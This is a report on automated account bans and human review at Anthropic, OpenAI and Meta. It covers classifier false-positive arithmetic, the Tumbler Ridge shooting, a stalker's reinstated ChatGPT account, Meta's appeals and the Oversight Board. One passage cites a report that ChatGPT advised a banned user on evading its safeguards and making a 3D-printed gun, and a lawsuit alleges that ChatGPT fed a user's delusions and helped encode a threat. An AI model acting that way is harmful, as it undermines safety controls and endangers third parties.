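The higher threshold avoids flagging 9,000 harmless conversations but misses 250 more abusive ones, a few of which may be serious if the classifier is meant to detect threats of violence. The good second check flags fewer harmless conversations and misses fewer abusive ones, though it still leaves 500 harmless conversations flagged. A second check helps more if its mistakes differ from the classifier's. A second Claude model that sees the same sentence may well make the same mistakes, and so may a person who sees only that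 sentence.

The result also depends heavily on how common the violation is. If 1 conversation in 100 were abusive, the original classifier would catch 95,000 abusive conversations and flag 9,900 harmless ones, so more than 90 per cent of its flags would be right. Networks of fake accounts are numerous and leave patterns that software can recognise, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times, so bans for such fraud may be very accurate. Real threats of violence are presumably much rarer. The error rate could therefore be low across all bans but high among bans for threats, and nobody outside the company can tell without a breakdown of Anthropic's figures by cause.

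Small error rates also add up for people who use a chatbot heavily. A user who has 500 harmless conversations in a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 39 per cent chance of at least one. If a single flag leads to a ban, as in Dana's case, more than a third of such users would be wrongly banned within a year. If the company waits for three flags, the share falls to about 1.4 per cent. Anthropic lists "repeated violations" among its reasons for banning accounts, which suggests that it often waits for more than one, although it doesn't say how many.

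### Jokes, dialect and missing context

These calculations assume that false flags fall at random, but they are more likely to fall repeatedly on people whose writing style the classifier misclassifies. Suppose Dana makes dark jokes whenever she is tired, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of her conversations instead of 0.1 per cent. Over 500 conversations, she is almost certain to get at least one false flag and has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least three. Waiting for repeated violations before banning an account protects the average user very well but hardly protects Dana, because the classifier keeps making the same mistake about her.

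Sarcasm is difficult to detect because a joke and a sincere threat can use the same words. The context shows that Dana's remark about burning down the office is a joke: an hour of broken formulas, no plan, and perhaps a request to try the formula again. A classifier that scores only the remark misses this context. Giving it the whole conversation helps when the clues are there, but some may be in earlier chats or known only to Dana.

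Idioms cause a similar problem. A hungry Briton may say "I could murder a curry". If the people who label the training examples don't know the phrase, they may mark it as violent, and the classifier will learn their mistake. Someone writing in a second language may also sound blunter than they mean to, especially when angry. Both could get more false flags than a user whose English resembles the training examples.

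Training can make this worse for writers of fiction. Anthropic says in its European overview that Claude learns to recognise harmful requests "disguised through clever framing or roleplay scenarios". This is sensible, since people do use stories to get round the rules, but a classifier built on a model trained to look for disguises may mistake a real story for a disguised request.

Dana could therefore learn little about her own chances from an average accuracy score. A better test would place the same sentence in a joking conversation and in a serious one, and count how often the classifier got both right. It would report errors separately for each language and dialect, and show how they changed when the classifier received one message, ten, or the whole chat. The person who sets the threshold needs these results, because even when the overall error rate is 0.1 per cent, the rate for one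 group could be ten times as high.

### What a banned user can do

To appeal a ban, a user has to log in to the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team can then investigate, but it sets no deadline for an answer and warns that replies are slower than normal after a recent launch. Users have to send an email to contest a warning, while members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity get a "Request a review" button. Users in the EU can also reach the company through a chat tool, its designated contact point under the Digital Services Act.

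Banned users can still export their data without contacting the company. This could help Dana a lot, because the hour of chat before her remark is her best evidence. However, Anthropic may restrict what users can export, depending on the violation, so a user suspected of something serious might be unable to get the conversation that would clear them. The reviewers could presumably still read it, but Dana would have to argue from memory.

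A banned user would also need to know what she was supposed to have done. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected online complaints from people who lost their accounts in October 2026 after uploading Russian passports for an identity check. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, said Anthropic had blocked him without explanation two days after charging him for his subscription. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by place and do not mention nationality. The company had not commented, and the cause remains unclear, particularly since some users with Chinese passports passed the same check.

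A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him that automated systems had found "a large number of signals associated with your account" that violated the Usage Policy, and that the team had reviewed them. The letter did not name the rule or describe any of the signals, so he could not tell from it whether to send proof of where he lived, explain a payment, or defend something he had typed. Another user said his own appeal had failed.

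The claim that a team reviewed the signals is also hard to assess. Users posted online that they were banned immediately after uploading their passports. If that is true of people who received the same letter, the team must have reviewed the signals before the upload or within moments of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. It doesn't publish how many of those accounts a person examined, how long they spent, or what power they had to stop the ban, so "reviewed by our team" could mean a careful investigation or just a click to confirm the ban.

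An appeal would be much more useful if the company named the rule and briefly described the evidence. The company has a fair reason to be brief with fraudsters, who could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time. That reason is much weaker for Dana. Telling her which sentence the classifier flagged as a threat would reveal little about how it works, and she could explain in a line that the sentence was a joke.

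### Suspensions with no judgement behind them

A company can also close accounts by accident, without judging anyone's conduct. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". *OpenAI incident* (2026), from the outage tracker Pingoru, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and took almost two hours to tell users that the suspensions were a mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that the whole incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored access, emailed the affected users, and also had to sort out their subscriptions and credits.

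Nothing suggests that OpenAI's systems were assessing behaviour when they suspended these accounts, so this should not be counted as a failure to recognise harmless behaviour. A fault like this is also easier to fix than a misjudgement. Many people lose access at once, so the company notices quickly, and it can restore everyone without asking each of them to prove their innocence. Dana's ban looks like any other ban for a threat, and unless she appeals, the company may never learn that it made a mistake.

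For the first two hours, however, suspended OpenAI customers could not tell which kind of error had occurred, and might have searched their old chats for a broken rule. Some would have appealed. A company that publishes appeal figures should list accounts it restores after a technical fault separately. Counting them as overturns would make its judgements look worse than they are, and leaving them out would hide the fact that some people wrongly lost access.

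Responsibility should be easier to trace here too. Matthias's argument about learning machines barely applies if the cause was an ordinary software fault, because engineers can usually identify the change that caused it and who approved that change. OpenAI's status page gives neither the cause nor the number of accounts affected. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) recorded another fault, which took about ten hours to resolve. Without an explanation of either incident, customers can't tell whether the two had the same cause, or whether OpenAI has fixed it.

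## Two ChatGPT accounts that people reviewed after an automated flag

OpenAI also closes ChatGPT accounts because of what their users type, and two of those closures have reached American courts. In the first, software flagged a user for violence, and people at the company reviewed her account, banned her and did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In the second, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that an employee lifted an automated ban on her stalker after one day. The plaintiffs in both cases complain that OpenAI did too little about dangerous users, whereas Dana would complain that a company treated a harmless user too harshly.

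People often propose human review as the remedy for bad automated decisions, and these cases help test whether human review makes decisions easier to trace. Most public information about OpenAI's internal decisions consists of the company's own account or allegations by people suing it.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. She injured about 25 others before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

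OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter of 26 February from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the policy but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

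The flag therefore led to two decisions with different thresholds, and Van Rootselaar's chats met only the lower one. A ban removes access to the product but does nothing else about the user, and the company can no longer see what they type. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

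Two days before the letter, OpenAI's leaders had met Canadian ministers. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Evan Solomon, as disappointed that the company brought "no substantial new safety measures". In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. She also disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, means or time. She wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the revised criteria if it discovered the account today.

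This admission helps trace the decision because it means the outcome depended on a rule that people wrote and later changed. The reviewers may have applied the old rule correctly, in which case the people to question are those who approved a rule that required so much evidence.

O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. She does not say whether anyone reviewed the cases that the old threshold had excluded. If the new rules were in force by January, reviewing the June bans again could have led to a referral before the attack. Companies normally test a new threshold on old cases to see how many more it would catch, so such a review would not have required much foresight.

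### Whether managers overruled the reviewers

British Columbia's government gives a different account of June 2025. In a suit filed in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the filing: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and says it would spend any money it wins on the community, including on a new school.

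Victims and their families had already made similar allegations. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. One suit alleges that 12 employees reviewed the chats and saw a serious threat, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

The September suits also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

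Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision, and said public relations had played no part. He added that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. O'Leary's statement that "we" did not identify imminent planning describes the company's conclusion, so it would be accurate even if a manager had overruled 12 reviewers who concluded the opposite. Kwon's statement clears Lehane, but it leaves open whether the reviewers recommended a referral and who made the final decision. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had debated whether to call the police before the company decided against it, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That makes a disagreement likely, but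 it doesn't show who settled it.

A manager who overruled the reviewers would not necessarily have committed misconduct. People who read violent chats all day may become too cautious or too hardened, and somebody has to weigh users' privacy. But overruling 12 trained people is a separate decision, and the manager should be able to explain what the reviewers got wrong. If the reviewers instead concluded that the chats did not meet the threshold, the suits are blaming the wrong people. The plaintiffs blame the most senior people, whereas in Elish's crumple zone the blame usually falls on the most junior. The plaintiffs may be right, but claims against senior people also offer more money and publicity.

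### The duty to warn and the sealed chats

In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the victims' cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws, and because many witnesses live there. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States.

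The families' Canadian law firm said it chose to sue in California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering (Darpan Magazine, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the additional lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI's main defence, set out in a motion that became public with fewer redactions on 7 December, is that no law required it to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) explains that the company rejects a comparison with psychotherapists, who have a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison is weak for most users, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients in person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom nobody at the company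 has met. It is stronger once employees have read a user's chats and discussed whether to call the police. A court could hold that a chatbot company has no duty to look for dangerous users but does have a duty to the potential victims of a user whose chats it has already reviewed.

OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behavior. By its count, the chatbot turned Van Rootselaar down over 1,800 times and suggested on more than 500 occasions that she get professional help. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, had reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to evade its safeguards and make a 3D-printed gun. Both accounts could be true of such a long set of conversations.

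The 1,800 refusals weaken the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they also support the argument that OpenAI should have warned the police, because so many refusals are a strong sign that something is wrong with a user. The published total doesn't show how many came from each of her two accounts. If many came from the second, ChatGPT kept refusing her requests while nobody at the company knew the account was hers.

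According to IT之家, OpenAI also said that in late 2025 she complained about the newer model and announced that she would switch to another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This weakens the link between ChatGPT and the attack, but it also gives reason to doubt that refusals or bans can stop a determined user, who can switch to another AI.

For most of the year, outsiders could not check either side's description of the chats. OpenAI refused to give the chats to the province. It had a legal argument for refusing, because the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, limits certain companies' disclosure of the contents of users' messages. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for lawyers, argues that the Act probably protects AI providers from having to hand over chats in response to a civil subpoena.

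When the plaintiffs quoted from the chats in their court papers, OpenAI asked the judge to keep those passages secret, citing the Act, privacy and the continuing police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Corley refused on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that she considered a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because the press had already covered much of the material. She allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs themselves had requested, for example of advice on making weapons. She also noted that neither the RCMP nor any agency in British Columbia had asked for secrecy. The order set the unsealing for 8 December, and OpenAI's requests to dismiss the suits were still undecided.

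The chats will help outsiders judge whether a reasonable reviewer would have seen a threat, but the information about who made the decision is in the company's internal messages. Plaintiffs normally get such messages in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. If OpenAI wins its motions, the suits may end before it has to produce them.

### The ban that lasted a day

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which Doe's lawyers filed in San Francisco in April 2026, describes the man in her case as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. It alleges that after months of heavy ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. It also alleges that when Doe ended their relationship, he had the chatbot write pseudo-clinical reports that scored her character, and sent them to her family and colleagues. Her lawyers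 did not have his chats when they wrote the complaint. They relied mainly on emails and reports he had sent her, including messages to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

The emails are good evidence of how the ban began and ended. Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI told the man that it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed at once. Later that day, the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would not consider further appeals. The next day, it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access and apologised for the inconvenience.

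They are much weaker evidence of who lifted the ban and why. The complaint attributes the reversal to a human member of the safety team, but the email is signed only "The OpenAI team" and gives no reason. Doe's lawyers allege that at the time of this review the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Their source is a screenshot that the man sent her on about 25 September, four weeks after the reversal, so the chats may not have existed when the account was restored.

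One of the titles may also be less sinister than it sounds. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that "fetal suffocation" refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen. One of the files the man listed for OpenAI, which concerns 400 million asphyxiations a night in the womb, supports this guess. Language like this may have set off the weapons flag, though nothing public confirms it.

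In that case the reviewer was right that the man was not planning a mass killing, but Doe was still in danger from him. A reviewer who only checks whether a flag was correct can clear a user who is dangerous for a different reason. This also matters for statistics like Anthropic's, in which an overturned ban looks like a corrected mistake, because overturning this ban may have been the mistake.

Within days of the reversal, the man emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team to demand compensation and the return of his paid subscription. He included a link to one of the reports on Doe, which had her full name in the title. An employee replied with advice about logging in. The man then wrote that he needed help "VERY FAST", that it was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too quickly to read them. According to the complaint, OpenAI restored his full subscription.

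On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI and asked for a permanent ban. A support worker who signed as "Jomar" called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said the company was carefully reviewing it. Doe heard nothing more. By her account, the company had received a flag, the man's own emails and a report from his victim, and nobody had connected them. The support worker could have been sincere and still had no power over the account, which is how Davies's accountability sink works.

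The man's messages became threats at the end of December. The complaint alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode one threat before sending it to her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental-health facility, but a judge ordered his release on 8 April because the state had failed to transfer him there in time.

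OpenAI suspended his account that same day. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it first learned of the situation then. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless "the situation" means his arrest or release.

Doe sued the next day. In an *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an emergency request for a temporary order, her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI keep the man off its products, check for new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, preserve his chats, and warn the police and any other potential victims named in them. OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected the rest, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked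 until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chats by 17 April.

Her lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the man had contacted her immediately after his release and that she now had armed security. Losing access to ChatGPT did not stop him from reaching her, although it may have made it harder for him to produce dozens of reports about her.

OpenAI objected that the order might violate the man's right to free speech. Its lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy agrees that the order raises serious constitutional problems, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and so could not defend himself. OpenAI could lawfully have cut him off on its own. Somewhat strangely, the constitutional objection applies to the order of a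 judge who heard arguments in open court and set a date to reconsider, but not to a company that banned the same man, rejected his appeal and reversed the decision a day later, all without explanation.

### How the facts became public

In both cases, OpenAI was the provider and the operator, and everyone could identify it as the company involved. OpenAI confirms that people reviewed the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, and in Doe's case it referred in its emails to a review by "our team". Outsiders still had to reconstruct the decisions from other sources.

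| What outsiders learned | How it became public | Time since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar and did not call the police | News reports | 8 months |
| The threshold for a referral in June 2025 | O’Leary's letter, after a meeting with ministers | 8 months |
| The investigators report to Kwon | His reply to the lawsuits | 15 months |
| Passages from Van Rootselaar's chats in the court papers | A judge's order | 18 months |
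| OpenAI upheld and then lifted the ban on Doe's stalker | Emails that he copied to Doe | 7 months |
| Who made the final decision in either case | Not public | |

Doe learned that OpenAI had banned her stalker only because he kept copying her into his correspondence. Otherwise, she would not have known that OpenAI had ever considered him dangerous, and her lawyers could not have asked why it changed its mind.

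Human review adds a decision that somebody needs to record. Engineers can in principle recover the score and threshold behind an automated ban, but when a reviewer recommends a referral in a meeting and a manager says no, there is no record unless one of them writes it down. OpenAI may well have detailed notes on both cases. If so, it could say which role made each final decision and why, without revealing anything a user typed.

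Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people who look at these safety systems are the people who make money from them. As a former employee and the co-director of a nonprofit working on AI risks, he has a position to promote. But the most informative disclosures followed pressure from reporters, ministers or courts, which supports his claim.

### How OpenAI describes its review now

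OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, the day before news of the first families' suits, describes the company's process in general terms. The process starts with classifiers, lists of blocked terms, software that matches known files and AI models that reason about a conversation. When one of these flags an account, trained staff review the exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for a more detailed review. If they find an offence that deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access to all their accounts immediately.

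A small number of cases go on to an in-depth investigation. Staff assess the risk using "structured criteria" and can consult experts in mental health and behaviour. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025 the test required credible and imminent *planning*. The new wording is much broader, because a person can pose a risk without planning anything.

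If done as described, this review would probably have saved Dana's account. But reviewers may not have time to read whole conversations, and courts have more evidence on that question from gig work than from chatbots.

OpenAI promises less in its terms for users. Its page *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days after the post, says that staff "may review" flagged content, that the company "may notify" a user of its reasons, and that it "may reassess" a decision on appeal. OpenAI commits only to reversing the action if an appeal succeeds. Because review is optional, a banned user cannot tell from the page whether anyone has looked at the account.

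The looser test for referrals also makes it harder to hold reviewers accountable. A rule that requires a target, a means and a time is crude, because it makes Dana, who named a building and a method, look more dangerous than a user who describes shootings for days without naming a school. But an outsider who has the chats can check whether a reviewer followed that rule. When the criteria are flexible, a reviewer can defend nearly any decision as a judgement on the case as a whole. OpenAI probably had to accept this to catch cases like Van Rootselaar's. The written reasons for each decision now matter more than the rule, and there is nothing in the April post about whether reviewers have to give any.

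### The case against telling the police more often

If OpenAI responded to a massacre by reporting every user whose chats alarm a reviewer, most of the people it reported could be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see alarming talk of violence from 50,000 users in a year, and that 50 of those users will go on to attack somebody. If the company reported all 50,000, police officers would have to visit a thousand people, on average, to meet one attacker, usually without knowing which one it was.

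A stricter threshold might report half of the attackers and 2 per cent of the others. The police would then get 1,024 names, about one in 41 of which would belong to an attacker. The other 25 attackers would go unreported. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many innocent people the police will visit for each attack the company might help prevent, and should be able to defend that number.

Wrongly reporting a user to the police can do more harm than wrongly banning them. If armed officers visit Dana because they think she plans to burn down her office, she could lose her job, or suffer worse if she panics. Novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and people describing abuse they have suffered all write about violence. OpenAI says it has to protect the privacy of the great majority who use ChatGPT responsibly, and O’Leary calls referrals "complex, challenging decisions". They are difficult,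 though the company also has an interest in saying so while it defends dozens of suits. Users who fear a chatbot will report them may also stop confiding in it, including people in a crisis whom it could have directed to a helpline.

Frequent referrals would also let the police learn more without a judge's approval. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that under the Stored Communications Act, investigators need a warrant to get a user's prompts and the model's replies. But the Act lets a company volunteer messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If companies treated every disturbing chat as an emergency, they would be searching their users' conversations on behalf of the police, and the warrant requirement would do little to protect users.

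These arguments are strongest against automatic reports and a low threshold. They are weaker against a referral after several trained people have read the chats and agreed that somebody is in danger, which the plaintiffs say happened in June 2025. They hardly apply to Doe, because her name was in the man's reports and she had asked for help herself, so OpenAI could have told her what it was doing about his account without sending anyone's chats to the police.

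Privacy also doesn't justify keeping the policy itself secret. Without identifying any user, OpenAI could publish how many accounts its reviewers considered for referral, how many they recommended, how often a manager overruled them and how many reports it made. In her letter, O'Leary committed the company to work with Canada on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The number of overruled recommendations would be the most revealing, because it would show whether the dispute over Tumbler Ridge concerns one unusual case or the company's usual practice.

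## Meta's account bans and the right to a second look

In both ChatGPT cases, OpenAI could at least cite a review by its staff. Many people whom Meta has banned from Facebook and Instagram complain that they never reached anyone who could look at their account.

### What users lost and what Meta admitted

Complaints multiplied in the summer of 2025, when users in several countries found that Meta had disabled their accounts, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster about the bans. They had lost photos and customers, and some worried that the police would get involved.

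Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, lost an Instagram business account she had built over nine years after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post compiling press reports on the bans, she appealed within minutes and Meta rejected the appeal. Meta restored the account only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company, which then apologised and admitted it had "got this wrong".

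Other users faced accusations of fraud. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from a *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026. According to Notebookcheck, Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but never identified the offending post. In Brazil, a local newspaper lost a Facebook page with 45,000 followers after Meta's software flagged three job listings as fraudulent. Its managers told LatAm Journalism Review (*Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*) that they had checked the vacancies with the employers before publishing.

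Meta can also identify prohibited content correctly but punish the wrong person. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, a classifier could have labeled it correctly and Meta would still have punished the victim of the hack. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until the *Times* intervened.

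In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook Groups, including communities for parents and birdwatchers. It denied any wider problem, though the BBC, as quoted on Slashdot, found that the company frequently reversed bans when journalists raised individual cases. Meta's South Korean office apologised for users' frustration after a regulator there asked for an explanation.

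Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of the company's content removals the previous month may have been mistakes. SmarterArticles reports that Meta has since put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. These figures could describe the same performance. If a network removes 0.4 per cent of all posts and one removal in five is a mistake, it wrongly removes 0.08 per cent of all posts. The lower figure is the chance that any given post will be removed by mistake. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who has just received a removal notice, because it is the chance that the notice is wrong. Both figures measure content removals, so they don't show how many accounts Meta has wrongly closed.

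Errors can also jump suddenly. Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled its false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

Journalists choose sympathetic cases, so Meta's reversals after press enquiries don't show what share of all bans is wrong. But they show that someone at the company could restore an account and often recognise the mistake quickly. Archer had to go to a broadcaster before someone with that power reviewed her account.

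### Jasmine Ault's appeal

Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto and works in marketing and communications, lost three accounts on 24 September 2026: a 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011, and an Instagram account for her dog. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026), she describes losing her memories and contacts together, so she couldn't tell friends that she hadn't blocked them. She had also used social media to attract consulting clients, who could no longer see her work.

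Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, according to CBC News reporting relayed by SmarterArticles. Within minutes of appealing, she received a message that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. Meta's only explanation for closing the Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules".

She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription launched with a promise of direct access to support. The service connected her to another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her "limit of support interactions". TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* describes her as completely shut out by Meta's customer service. Meta had not replied to The Canadian Press when the agency first published its article. Meta later referred the agency to a blog post about its support services, which included a March update on its AI support assistant.

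Nobody outside Meta has established whether the ban was wrong. Ault suspects somebody tried to hack her, because she found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban and Meta's records linked her phone number to a person in India. An employee with access to the login history could probably test that theory quickly. Even if Meta had a good reason for the ban, Ault couldn't respond to it because she didn't know what it was.

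Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University in Toronto, told the agency that people mistake such cases for customer service when they are about "platform accountability". A chatbot can help a customer find a menu or reset a password, but it can't justify Meta's decision. If it also can't reverse that decision, it works like Davies's accountability sink. An employee with no authority over an account may still mention an odd case to a colleague, but when a chatbot closes a ticket, nobody at Meta learns of the case unless someone there has decided to read the closed tickets.

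### The Oversight Board's first case on a ban

Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions. In January 2026 the Board took up its first case about a permanently disabled account. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the company referred the case because it created tension between safety, voice and dignity.

The Oversight Board's decision of 4 June, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account's owner had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. He had also directed a sexual insult at her, used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and posted a picture of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call to deport them. Meta reviewed the posts about the journalist together only because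 she knew people who worked at Meta. After their first complaint, it removed the insult but missed the threats. After their second, it found the threats and disabled the account.

The Board upheld the ban because it considered the threats credible and saw no sign that they were figurative. The user had also ignored many warnings. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. They could do little to deter him because he made his threats in ordinary posts. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had very few penalties between blocking live video and banning the user.

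The Board upheld this ban but criticized the system behind it. Meta disables accounts either for accumulated strikes, which are recorded violations that expire after a year, or for a single violation that it considers "egregious". The Board found that Meta's explanations don't clearly distinguish these two grounds and contradict each other. One page sets a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten. The Board also found no clear framework for staff deciding egregious cases, only broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could reach different results from the same facts.

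More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, and most came from users who either didn't know why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation, and others said it had refused their appeals within moments. Some had lost accounts that strangers had hacked. The comments can't establish an error rate, because the people who write in are those with a grievance, but they closely match Ault's experience three months later.

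None of these users could bring their own ban to the Board, because it has no authority to hear individual appeals about accounts. For the test case, Meta chose a ban that few people would oppose. In Bovens's terms, the Board is a forum, but Meta, the actor, decides which bans come before it.

The decision also required little of Meta, which had promised to implement it and so only had to leave the account disabled. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles for the industry but no formal recommendations. Board member Michael McConnell called the bans that users complain about "unexplained" and said appeals were often unavailable, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). Meta said it would respond in two months.

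A new case may produce firmer demands. The Oversight Board's 2 December announcement, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account permanently. The owner did not appeal. Although a person reviewed the account, the Board still wants to know how much context reviewers should consider before closing an account over its profile.

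Under a programme called cross-check, Meta can designate important accounts so that a person reviews them before the company acts. It had not included No Kings, an American protest movement whose Instagram account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reported the disappearance the same day. Meta restored the account after about 90 minutes (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*), but the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. Meta called the suspension an error and said very frequent posting can trigger its automated systems.

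Frequent posting is normal on the day of a protest, and a reviewer who knew the date would probably have seen that. In a statement three days later, the Oversight Board (2026) argued that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error and questioned why cross-check hadn't covered the account. The movement still got its account back within hours, which suggests that how quickly Meta restores an account depends heavily on who is complaining.

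### An appeal procedure written into law

European users have a legal right to much of what the Board asks Meta to provide voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out several steps between a ban and a court case. The Hansons' business is in Portugal, so they should be able to use these steps.

| Step | What the user gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | A notice of what the company decided, why, and how to challenge it | No later than the start of the restriction |
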